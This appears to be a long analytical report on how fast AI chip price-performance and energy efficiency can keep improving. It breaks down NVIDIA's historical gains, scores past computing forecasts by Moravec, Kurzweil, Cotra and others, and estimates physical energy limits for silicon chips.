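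NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in 2024 that his company's chips had become 1,000 times as fast at AI in eight years. That is growth of 138% a year, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider badly inflated. Huang compared a 2016 chip working on 16-bit numbers with a 2024 chip working on 4-bit numbers and skipping zeros. Dividing by four for the shorter numbers and by two for the skipped zeros leaves a speedup of about 130 times, or 84% a year.

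In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk to chip engineers, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) addressed a similar claim, that the speed at which one chip runs a trained AI model had risen a thousandfold in ten years. He divided the gain among its sources. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the first Blackwell chip, the B200, for a total gain of about 5,000 times.

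| Source of the gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16 | 32 | Two more halvings at most |
| Specialized instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | Very little |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 | Some, slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 | Depends on the AI model |
| More silicon per chip | – | 2 | Yes, at a price |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,800 | |

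The step from the H100 to the B200 shows how hard the gains have become to repeat. The B200's rating is five times the H100's. Using shorter numbers accounts for a factor of two, and joining two of the largest dies (pieces of silicon) that a factory can make accounts for another factor of two. Smaller transistors contributed only a factor of about 1.2.

Specialized instructions save energy by doing more calculation per instruction. Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that this overhead takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. An instruction that multiplies whole tables of numbers does 160 picojoules of useful work, and by Dally's figures the overhead falls to 16% of that work.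 Eliminating the remaining overhead would reduce the total energy by only about 14%, so NVIDIA can't get another factor of 12.5 from the same idea.

Skipping zeros is similar. The hardware requires at least two numbers in every group of four to be zero, and it avoids multiplying those zeros. Chips could skip more, but only if the AI model still works with more of its numbers set to zero. Many models don't use even the existing feature, so they gain nothing from the factor of two.

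Customers have to pay for the extra silicon, so its factor of two adds little to a forecast of price-performance. Dally gives a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency over the same twelve years, so the chip that is 5,000 times as fast also uses about four times as much power.

Smaller transistors are the only source of improvement in the table that resembles the original Moore's law, and they contributed a factor of 3 in twelve years, or less than 10% a year. This figure understates their importance, because the specialized circuits need space that only denser chips provide. Rahman attributes the improvement partly to rising transistor counts, along with specialized design. The division among sources also depends partly on how the gains are counted. The Next Platform's report on Dally's talk splits the same thousandfold gain into factors of 2.5 for smaller transistors and faster clocks, 4 for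 precision and 100 for everything else.

Epoch's hardware database suggests a less pessimistic floor of about 20% a year, the rate at which raw operations per second grew without the additional gains from tensor cores and lower precision. A forecaster who thinks those gains are nearly exhausted could use 20% as the future growth rate.

### Why precision cannot keep falling

Shorter numbers have helped more than anything else in Dally's table, because the work of multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, and a multiplier circuit does much the same with bits. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, about a fifteenth as much. Numbers a quarter as long take about a sixteenth of the work to multiply,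 which is why Dally credits precision with a factor of 16 where The Next Platform counts 4.

The reduction from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach the limit of a single bit. Even if each of those still doubled the speed, together they would increase it by a factor of four, the same gain as four years of growth at 41% a year.

Those two halvings may lose too much accuracy to be usable anyway. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced whole numbers, a true value of 1.5 must be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Dally shows that spacing the values by equal ratios cuts the worst error to 9%. Two of the bits then cover the range, and the other two fill in the values between the powers of two. Without those last two bits, only the powers of two are left, and the worst error is 33% again.

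AI models tolerate large rounding errors because each output combines thousands of products whose errors partly cancel. Training tolerates less rounding because it makes many tiny adjustments to the model's parameters, and rounding erases any adjustment smaller than half the distance to the next available value. Engineers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the parameters and use short numbers only for the multiplications.

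They also attach a shared scale factor to each small group of numbers, so that the few available values cover the group's range. In a method that Dally describes, one factor applies to 16 to 64 numbers. An 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, which is negligible for a 16-bit number but adds a quarter to the size of a 2-bit number. Shortening the numbers also doesn't reduce the time and energy that a chip uses for other things, so each halving helps less than the one before.

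Dally still expects hardware to become about ten times as efficient by using better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data, but he doesn't say when. If this took twelve years, the growth rate would be 21% a year, close to that of raw operations in Epoch's database. His figures for the past twelve years work out to 81% a year.

### Why each doubling costs more

For decades, engineers could plan on shrinking transistors further. In Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's own blog, Dally says that each new processor now requires inventing and testing new ingredients. He leads more than 300 researchers who look for them.

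In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that, across the chip industry, doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. If the requirement kept growing at that pace, doubling density every two years for another fifty years would take roughly 30 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. That isn't obviously impossible, since the industry has already managed an 18-fold increase, but the extra researchers would need funding.

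Factories raise a similar problem. Those that make the most advanced chips cost on the order of $20 billion each, and only a few companies still build them. So far, sales have grown fast enough to pay for the next factory. The AI boom helps, and its end would make new factories harder to finance. Anyone who forecasts steady hardware progress is therefore assuming that customers will keep buying enough chips to pay for it.

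High demand also lets sellers charge more. NVIDIA's margins are large, and if competition shrank them, performance per dollar would jump without any technical progress. This could happen only once, and it would leave NVIDIA with less money for research.

The memory-chip shortage of 2026 is raising the cost of AI hardware, but manufacturers can relieve it by building more capacity, so it should affect a forecast for the next few years much more than one for the 2070s. Epoch's price data end in 2025 and so leave out most of the shortage's effect.

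### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Many forecasts of AI progress use growth rates far above 49%, because they combine better hardware with larger budgets and better algorithms. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, multiply three yearly factors:

- 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys
- 2.5 for investment in hardware
- 3 for algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result

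Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. It grows by a factor of 11.25 a year, rounded down here to tenfold. If tenfold growth continued for ten years, effective compute would increase by a factor of 10 billion.

A researcher with a fixed budget doesn't benefit from growth in investment, so Genewein and colleagues leave that factor out when they estimate how fast the cost of running a fixed AI workload might fall. The remaining factors combine to 4.5 a year, but the estimate uses 4. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $240,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Using 4 assumes hardware growth of 33% a year, so this example already fits the lower measurements in the table above.

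But nearly all of the fall to $1,000 depends on algorithms. Hardware growth by a factor of 1.5 a year compounds to a factor of 58 over ten years, which would bring the $1 billion down to only $17 million. Algorithmic progress by a factor of 3 a year compounds to 59,000. Anyone who quotes the example as a consequence of Moore's law is off by several orders of magnitude.

The hardware factor can probably last longest, though perhaps not at 1.5. Genewein and colleagues describe 1.5 as the average over six decades, but Epoch's study of 2006 to 2021 found about 1.33.

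Spending will hit a limit first. Epoch's data add up to AI chip sales of $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, so spending tripled and then rose by 63%. If it grew 2.5-fold every year from 2025, it would exceed the world's present annual output, about $115 trillion, by 2032. At 63% a year, this would take about thirteen years. For single machines, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the cost of the leading one at $7 billion in March 2025 and, by extrapolation, $200 billion in 2030, when it would need 9 gigawatts of power. According to the study, the money can likely be found, but power will probably be a constraint.

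The figure 2.5 appears in several places with different meanings, so it is easy to misuse. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. That figure already includes better hardware, and dividing it by 1.49 to remove that improvement leaves spending growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.5 would count the hardware improvement twice. In the same dashboard, the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. Spending on the largest runs can grow faster than total spending for a while, but only by taking a growing share of it.

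The algorithmic factor is the hardest to judge. Genewein and colleagues cite about a decade of evidence for it, including studies of the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Recent prices have fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That drop also reflects cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition, and the data cover only a few years. Genewein and colleagues report that the same study puts the algorithmic part at a factor of about 3 a year for models that anyone can download.

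No known law limits this rate, but each task needs some minimum number of operations, and nobody knows how close current methods are to it. If algorithms stopped improving early, costs would fall much less. For example, if algorithms improved threefold a year for five years and then not at all, while hardware improved by a factor of 1.5 a year throughout, the $1 billion workload would still cost about $71,000 after ten years.

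For some experiments, the algorithmic factor is 1. A simulation of a million generations of evolving organisms, with specified rules for each organism, has a fixed set of steps. A programmer may find a faster way to carry them out, but gains from training language models more efficiently don't transfer, so a researcher planning such a simulation should extrapolate from hardware alone. For other experiments, Genewein and colleagues caution that more capable AI may need far more computing, so the work people want done can stay expensive even as the cost of today's work falls sharply.

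### From ten years to fifty

In Epoch's price data, an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. Over four years of use, that is $6,500 a year, so an experiment that needs a thousand H100s for a year costs about $6.5 million in chips alone. The table shows how this cost would change at various growth rates. The 36% and 66% rows are the ends of Epoch's interval, and the 49% row is its center.

| Growth per year | Factor after 10 years | Cost of the experiment after 10 years | Factor after 50 years |
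|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | $1.05 million | 9,100 |
| 30% | 14 | $470,000 | 5.0 × 10^5 |
| 36% | 22 | $300,000 | 4.7 × 10^6 |
| 41% (doubling every 2 years) | 32 | $200,000 | 3.4 × 10^7 |
| 49% | 54 | $120,000 | 4.6 × 10^8 |
| 66% | 160 | $41,000 | 1.0 × 10^11 |

After ten years, the top of Epoch's interval gives 7 times as much computing per dollar as the bottom, and after fifty years, 21,000 times as much. The interval reflects only the scatter of twelve quarterly figures around a steady trend. It doesn't allow for the trend itself changing, although the growth rate rose from 6% a year to about 100% within those twelve quarters.

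For the next ten years, a range of 30% to 50% a year seems reasonable. It covers almost every measurement above, and the old two-year doubling lies near the middle. After ten years of growth at these rates, the experiment would cost between $110,000 and $470,000, a range that a university group can plan with.

Any constant growth rate is hard to defend over fifty years, because much of the recent growth came from sources that are running out. Suppose that price-performance grows 40% a year for ten years, 20% for the next fifteen as the gains from precision and specialized circuits fade, and 10% for the last twenty-five, when better manufacturing is almost the only source left. The total factor is about 4,800, instead of 34 million. On a fixed budget, a parallel computation that takes a year today would then take almost two hours rather than one second.

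This scenario may be too pessimistic, because it includes only the kinds of progress that engineers can already name. In 1975, Moore thought that clever circuit design could contribute at most another factor of four, and thirty years later clock rates stopped rising. Price-performance kept growing both times, helped by inventions that a careful forecaster at the time would have left out.

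## How earlier forecasts of computing power turned out

Forecasters have extrapolated Moore's law for decades, and the target dates of several forecasts have now passed. Scoring them fairly requires adjusting for inflation, since $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 in 2025. Numerical precision matters even more, because a 4-bit operation does not fulfil a forecast made for 32-bit operations. The scores below adjust for US consumer prices. They use peak speeds and list prices, which makes the forecasts look slightly more accurate.

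### What $1,000 would buy

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second, before 2030. He chose this figure because he estimated that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large. His forecast of speed and price can be checked without settling whether a machine that fast could match a brain.

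The hardware forecast is roughly on course for graphics chips. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a card for home computers, came out in 2025 at $1,999, almost exactly $1,000 in 1998 money, and performs 1.05 × 10^14 32-bit operations per second. But the card alone uses up the whole budget, and a complete $2,000 computer had a card less than half as fast. Speed per dollar therefore has to slightly more than double before 2030 for the forecast to hold.

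But Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer, and by that measure his forecast is far off. A 16-core desktop processor that runs at 5 GHz and completes five instructions per clock cycle in each core manages 400,000 MIPS, 1/250 of what he forecast. He knew that a computer could be much faster at one specialized task than at general computing. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 for anything else.

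Moravec thought computer performance was doubling every 12 months and that the pace might increase. AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS available, so yearly doubling would have reached his target around 2016. His forecast held because his deadline allowed for a doubling time as long as 1.8 years. He expected the gains to come from replacing transistors with components that exploit quantum interference, but such components played no part.

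Moravec later became more pessimistic. Grace (2015) reports that in 2009 he put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS and thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years because cost reductions had slowed. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with his earlier estimate. In 2009, graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars already performed about 10^12 32-bit operations per second, a hundred times his figure for the home computer. His earlier forecast was fairly good, and he revised it because he looked at the processor, the part whose improvement had slowed.

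The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. He fitted a curve to 49 machines from across the twentieth century, using a formula in which the growth rate keeps rising. The formula gives 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second for 2000 and 1.1 × 10^16 for 2023, with the doubling time falling from 1.2 years to 0.9 over that period.

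In 2023, $1,000 of 2001 money was worth about $1,720. At the list price of the RTX 4090, then the fastest card for home computers, that sum bought 8.9 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second, 225 times fewer than Kurzweil forecast. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because he was counting the simpler calculations that neural networks need. With 8-bit operations the figure is 7 × 10^14, still 28 times fewer than he forecast. Kurzweil's own chart also shows a large shortfall. In the interview Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he gives 130 billion calculations per second per constant dollar for the latest machine on a graph that ends in 2023. For $1,000 that makes 1.3 × 10^14, about 150 times fewer than he forecast.

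His mistake was to assume that the pace of the 1990s, when clock rates were rising fast and prices were falling, would continue. His accelerating curve made little difference, since doubling once a year from the same starting point gives almost the same value for 2023. From that starting point, 32-bit speed per dollar actually doubled about every 1.5 years. He also expected neural-network calculations to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, but the RTX 4090 does 8-bit operations only eight times as fast as 32-bit ones.

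His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. He expected them to reach 2 × 10^16 by 2010. The fastest machine that year ran at 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 64 bits, about an eighth of his figure, but Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013, three years late. Unlike home computer owners, governments could make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

Kurzweil then lowered his forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s. The 2001 formula gives roughly a hundred times as much for those years. Even the lower figure looks unattainable at 32-bit precision. Reaching it at 4-bit precision would require speed per dollar to double about every 1.1 years from 2025 on.

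### The expectation gap

In *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a National Research Council committee of American computer scientists and engineers forecast a sharp slowdown in single-processor performance, which it measured by clock rate. Performance had grown about 100-fold per decade until 2004, but the committee expected it only to double per decade afterwards because chips had become too hot. It called the difference between the old trend and the new one the "expectation gap" and estimated it at about a factor of 10 in 2010 and 100 by 2020.

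These numbers aren't quite consistent. If one line rises 100-fold per decade and the other twofold, the gap between them is 10-fold after six years but more than 500-fold after sixteen. *The Future of Computing Performance* (Fuller and Hill 2011), a set of slides about the study, labels the largest gap on the same chart as about 75-fold. The committee evidently drew its dashed line less steeply than its text implies.

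Even the pessimistic forecast for clock rate was too high. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004 and 5.3 GHz in 2020, a factor of 1.4 in sixteen years, whereas doubling every decade would have given a factor of 3. But processors also did more per clock cycle. Hennessy (2020) tracks single-core performance by the highest score each year on SPECint, a standard set of test programs. By the growth rates in his textbook with Patterson, these scores rose about tenfold between 2003 and 2020. At the earlier rate of 52% a year, they would have risen about 1,200-fold, so the gap was a factor of about 125. The committee's forecast of a factor of 100 was good, although the committee had plotted a different measure.

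Meanwhile, other quantities kept growing. NVIDIA's leading data center chip had about 3 billion transistors in 2010 and 54 billion in 2020. Its 32-bit speed rose from 1.0 × 10^12 to 1.95 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a factor of 19. Someone who had read the committee's chart as a forecast for computing in general would have missed nearly all of this growth, though it was still well short of the old rate of 100-fold per decade. The old trend appears to have sped up, with a factor of 300, only if one compares 32-bit operations in 2010 with 16-bit matrix operations in 2020.

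The committee had tried to prevent the opposite misreading. Fuller and Hill quote *The Economist* as stating in February 2010, several years after clock rates had stalled, that processing power doubles, or its price halves, every 18 months or so.

Other researchers also expected parallel chips to disappoint. CCC Blog (2011) reports on a conference paper that forecast a "24-fold gap" between multicore chips and Moore's law by 2024, because of limits on power. The paper forecast a 7.9-fold speedup over five generations of chips, compared with 32-fold if each generation doubled performance. The "gap" of 24 is the difference between these two figures, and their ratio is only about 4. AMD's largest server processor of 2024 has 192 cores and draws about four times as much power as Intel's largest of 2010, which had 8 cores. That is a sixfold gain in cores per watt, before counting the improvement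 in each core. For a fixed power budget, the forecast was about right or somewhat pessimistic, but customers turned out to be willing to pay for more power.

### Operations per dollar since 2020

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it might take to train very capable AI, using brains and evolution as guides, and when someone could afford it. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double roughly every 2.5 years around 2025. In the passage Epoch AI quotes, she describes this as slower than Moore's law but faster than the pace from about 2008 to 2018, which she puts at one doubling every 3 to 4 years.

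Cotra's assumed rate multiplies computation per dollar by 4 in five years. Epoch later measured growth of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025, which would multiply it by 7.3 over five years. If the newest chips are rated at 8 bits instead of 4, the rate is about 40% and the factor 5.4. Cotra's assumption was a little low, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The comparison is approximate because she was forecasting useful computation per dollar, which also depends on how long buyers keep their chips and how much of the peak speed they get.

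Her estimate for the recent past was less accurate. She put the doubling time at 3 to 4 years, but Epoch found about 2.5 years for 2006 to 2021, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. She expected growth to speed up, but it had probably been at the rate she forecast all along. Her forecast rate agrees with Epoch's, but this doesn't test the forecast, because nearly all of Epoch's data come from before she made it.

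In December 2022, Epoch used transistor size and the number of cores on a chip to forecast that the 32-bit speed of graphics chips would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The RTX 5090 reached the bottom of that range in 2025, so the ceiling is untested. NVIDIA's B300 performs about 1.5 × 10^16 operations per second, far above the ceiling, but these are 4-bit operations, which the forecast didn't cover.

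### Forecasts that progress would stop

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for about fifty years. Moravec describes many articles making this prediction in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometers across. Engineers warned that chips would overheat, that wires would interfere with each other and that random variation would ruin the smallest components. Manufacturers solved these problems, partly with techniques that research laboratories had developed years earlier.

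In 1996 another wave of articles suggested that progress in electronics might end within a decade, citing problems such as billion-dollar factories and rising heat. Moravec dismissed these articles too. He was right about the factories, which now cost about twenty times as much, and about the number of components on a chip, which kept growing. But heat stopped the growth of clock rates within about a decade, close to when the articles had suggested progress might end.

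Even the optimistic Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to take over. In 2017 Brooks declared the law "over after a solid fifty year run". He compared a digital circuit's task to telling whether a pile of sand is there. Engineers can keep halving the pile, but only until a single grain is left.

Transistor density has kept growing since then. NVIDIA's top data center chip of 2017 had about 26 million transistors per square millimeter, and its Blackwell chips of 2024 have about 130 million. That is a fivefold increase in seven years, or a doubling every three years. An average Blackwell transistor, with its share of the wiring, still takes up a square more than 300 atoms on a side, which leaves room for many more halvings (although parts of a transistor are only a few atoms thick). If Brooks meant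 that doubling every two years was over, he was right. He also limited his claim to what fits on silicon, and he expected the end of the law to open opportunities for new kinds of computer design, which the growth of AI chips bears out.

Whether Moore's law has failed depends on the doubling time one takes it to predict. Intel's 4004 of 1971 had about 190 transistors per square millimeter, and Apple's A14 phone chip of 2020 had about 134 million, so density doubled every 2.5 years on average. After 33 years, a quantity that doubles every 2.5 years falls tenfold behind one that doubles every two years, even if its growth never slows. Hennessy marks a tenfold shortfall for Intel's processors against Moore's law, but someone who assumes a longer doubling time can see an unbroken trend in similar data.

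Participants in an online debate in 2021 made forecasts for 2028 that are possible to check already, at least in part. One expected chips to roughly follow an industry roadmap that pointed to 10^9 transistors per square millimeter, 20 times the density of NVIDIA's chips at the time. Those chips date from 2020, and Blackwell was 2.6 times as dense four years later. At that pace, density in 2028 would be about a third of the roadmap's figure. (The roadmap gives the density of logic circuits alone, which is higher than a whole chip's average.)

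Another participant gave a 65% chance that chips would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundred times as many. He expected at least half the gain, in orders of magnitude, to come from low-precision circuits, but he didn't say which precision would count. NVIDIA's B200 performs about three times as many 16-bit operations per joule as its A100 of 2020. The B300 performs about 14 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the A100 performs 16-bit ones. The tenfold improvement has therefore already happened if 4-bit operations count, but it probably won't happen by 2028 if only 16-bit operations do.

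### How wide an interval to use

For each forecast that can be scored, the last column of the table converts the error to a ten-year horizon, assuming the error compounds steadily.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Forecast | Reached | Error | Error per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, $1,000 in 2023, scored at 32 bits | 22 | 2 × 10^16 | 8.9 × 10^13 | 225 times too high | 12 |
| The same, scored at 8 bits | 22 | 2 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^14 | 28 times too high | 4.5 |
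| Kurzweil, fastest supercomputer in 2010, 64 bits | 9 | 2 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 8 times too high | 10 |
| National Research Council, single-processor gap in 2020 | 9 | 100 | about 125 | 1.3 times too low | 1.3 |
| Cotra, growth of computation per dollar, 2020–2025 | 5 | 4 | 5.4 to 7.3 | 1.3 to 1.8 times too low | 1.8 to 3.3 |

Moravec's forecast isn't due until the end of 2029. Its error will be small if computing power is measured on graphics chips, but is on track to be a factor of about 5 per decade if measured in ordinary instructions.

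The largest errors came from assuming that the fastest recent growth would continue, or from readers applying a forecast of one quantity to another. People who predicted an end to this growth had usually identified a real obstacle, but they underestimated how many other ways there were to get more computing out of a chip. Much of the remaining disagreement is about units, and forecasters could have avoided it by stating the numerical precision, the year of the dollars, and whether the price covers a chip or a whole computer.

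Five scores are too few for statistics, and they come from forecasts that people still remember. As a rough guide, a forecast of price-performance should allow for being ten times too high or three times too low per decade. If the forecast is a doubling every two years, that means growth of between 12% and 59% a year. The range of 30% to 50% suggested earlier for the next ten years reflects recent hardware trends, while the wider range also allows for surprises like those that earlier forecasters missed. Under the wider range, the experiment that costs $6.5 million in chips today would cost between $64,000 and $2 million in ten years. Over fifty years, price-performance could grow by a factor of anywhere from about 340 to 10 billion, and a parallel computation that takes a year today would take between 3 milliseconds and 26 hours.

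## How energy per operation limits the extrapolation

The price of electricity limits the upper part of that range. A cheaper chip doesn't reduce the electricity bill unless it also performs more operations per joule. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the example of an H100, which sold for about $30,000 in August 2023. Running it at full power for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became free but no more efficient, the cost of computing would fall by a factor of only 11.

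Koomey's law, the energy-efficiency counterpart of Moore's law, is the observation that the number of operations per joule doubles at regular intervals. Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of 1.5 years for 1946 to 2000 and 2.7 years since then. One computation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes on the order of a picojoule in modern AI chips (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*).

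The current rate of improvement in energy efficiency depends on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a doubling time of 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.7 years for GPUs in general. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 2 years for the leading AI chips working on 16-bit numbers. None of these rates can last indefinitely, because ordinary chips erase information, which takes a minimum amount of energy.

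### Landauer's principle

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information releases heat. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a processor, turns two input bits into one output bit, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. When the output is 0, three different inputs could have produced it, and the circuit keeps no record of which one did. The lost information ends up in the random motion of atoms, which is heat. The minimum heat for each erased bit is

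E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the factor ln 2.)

A switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy would be useless, because thermal motion would keep flipping it. An energy barrier holds the switch in position, and the chance that heat pushes it over falls exponentially with the barrier's height. As a rule of thumb, a barrier n times as high as Landauer's minimum fails once in 2^n attempts, which is half the time at n = 1 and about once in a thousand at n = 10. If a tenth of an H100's 80 billion transistors switch on each clock tick, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches per second. Limiting the chip to one error a year takes n = 89.

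Ho and colleagues assume that reliable switching needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy, or somewhat more. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, estimates that today's chips use about a million times the minimum per switch.

Landauer's principle alone doesn't tell a forecaster when progress will stop, because the answer depends on how many bits each operation erases. Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, tried two assumptions for an Intel server processor. If every transistor erased a bit in every computation, Koomey's law at its old rate would close the gap in less than 18 years. If a 64-bit computation erased only 64 bits, it would take up to 59 years. (The efficiency figures they give actually imply about 8 and 49 years.)

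### The limit for silicon chips

Ho and colleagues instead estimated what the best possible conventional silicon chip would have to do for each operation. They chose 4-bit operations, which need the least energy of the formats AI developers might use, so their limit is optimistic.

The estimate starts with the energy transistors use to switch. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any one clock cycle, so an operation takes at least 30 switches. Real chips also need transistors to control the work. Dividing the H100's transistors by the 16-bit operations it completes per cycle gives 148,000 per operation. Even if only a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times as many as the multiplication should need. The estimate therefore allows 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, at 3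 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules each.

Each switch also charges a wire, which takes energy that likewise depends on capacitance and the square of the voltage. A wire's capacitance per centimeter has hardly changed since 2007, so most of the savings have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. Ho and colleagues put today's wiring at about 240 nanometers per transistor and allow for a reduction to between 190 and 12.5 nanometers. They also allow for the voltage to fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.6 and 0.1. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its current when on would then be only about four times its current when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the lower voltage saved.

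Leakage matters little. By their figures, 80 billion transistors of the older flat design would leak 520 watts, while the same number of modern ones, whose gates wrap around the channel that carries the current, would leak about 0.01 watts. This holds only if the voltage stays high enough, so leakage may not be negligible at the lowest voltage in the range.

Ho and colleagues then drew values at random from all these ranges and added up the energy. Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so the range within one standard deviation is 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16.

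At the central estimate, an operation takes 2.1 × 10^-16 joules, about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The middle of each range gives a factor of 60 for reliable switching, 300 for the number of switches, and two for the wires. The remaining factor of two comes from uncertainty, since an operation takes a lot of energy if either the switches or the wires turn out to need a lot.

A whole computer would probably stop improving well before this limit, because the estimate counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Fetching a bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules today. At that rate, fetching one 4-bit number would take as much energy as 94,000 operations at the limit, so a chip would have to use each number about that many times before its arithmetic used more energy than its memory. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) says that moving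 data already takes more energy than computing with it.

### How much room is left

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues count one 16-bit operation as sixteen 4-bit operations, because multiplying 16-bit numbers takes sixteen times as much work. On that basis, the limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

The remaining factor is about the same for 2026 chips. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs imply 1.4 × 10^13 4-bit training operations per joule, and the limit is about 340 times as high. This factor exceeds 207, even though the chips have improved, because a Rubin GPU performs only about nine 4-bit operations in the time of one 16-bit operation, rather than sixteen. For 16-bit operations, the remaining factor is about 180.

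These figures attribute all of the site's power to the GPUs. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a second-hand source, lists 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for the GPU alone, which would reduce the remaining factor to 240 to 310 at 4 bits and 130 to 170 at 16 bits.

| Starting point | Remaining factor | Doublings | Limit reached at 2 years per doubling | Limit reached at 2.7 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
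| H100 in 2023, 16-bit | 207 | 7.7 | 2038 | 2044 |
| Rubin site in 2026, 16-bit | 180 | 7.5 | 2041 | 2046 |
| Rubin site in 2026, 4-bit | 340 | 8.4 | 2043 | 2049 |

The factor-of-five uncertainty moves the dates in the last column by about six years either way. Progress would more likely slow as it neared the limit than stop abruptly there.

Cutting energy per operation by a factor of 200 provides 7.6 doublings, but doing a year's computation in a second requires 25. The other 17 would have to come from using more power. A year of work on one H100 takes 2.2 × 10^10 joules now and would take 1.1 × 10^8 at the limit. A chip at that limit would have to draw 107 megawatts to do the work in one second. At the H100's 700 watts, it would take about 42 hours.

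The limit also sets a minimum cost. The experiment priced earlier, a thousand H100s for a year, costs $6.5 million in chips and uses about $610,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If price-performance doubled every two years for fifty years, the chips would cost 19 cents. The electricity would still cost about $3,000 at the limit, so the whole experiment could become at most about 2,400 times cheaper. That is half the factor of 4,800 in the earlier scenario of slowing growth, and far below the factor of 34 million from a steady two-year doubling.

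An experiment that can switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers might cut its energy per operation by up to another factor of 16, and cheaper electricity would lower the minimum cost per operation in proportion. The energy limit does not affect forecasts for the next ten years, because a cost that halves every two years takes about 22 years to fall by a factor of 2,400.

### A training run in ten seconds

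Suppose an AI company wants to do a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times the size assumed earlier for a leading AI model. At 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, the run takes 1.1 × 10^11 joules, which is about 29,000 kilowatt-hours, or $3,000 of electricity. To finish in ten seconds, the machine has to draw about 11 gigawatts.

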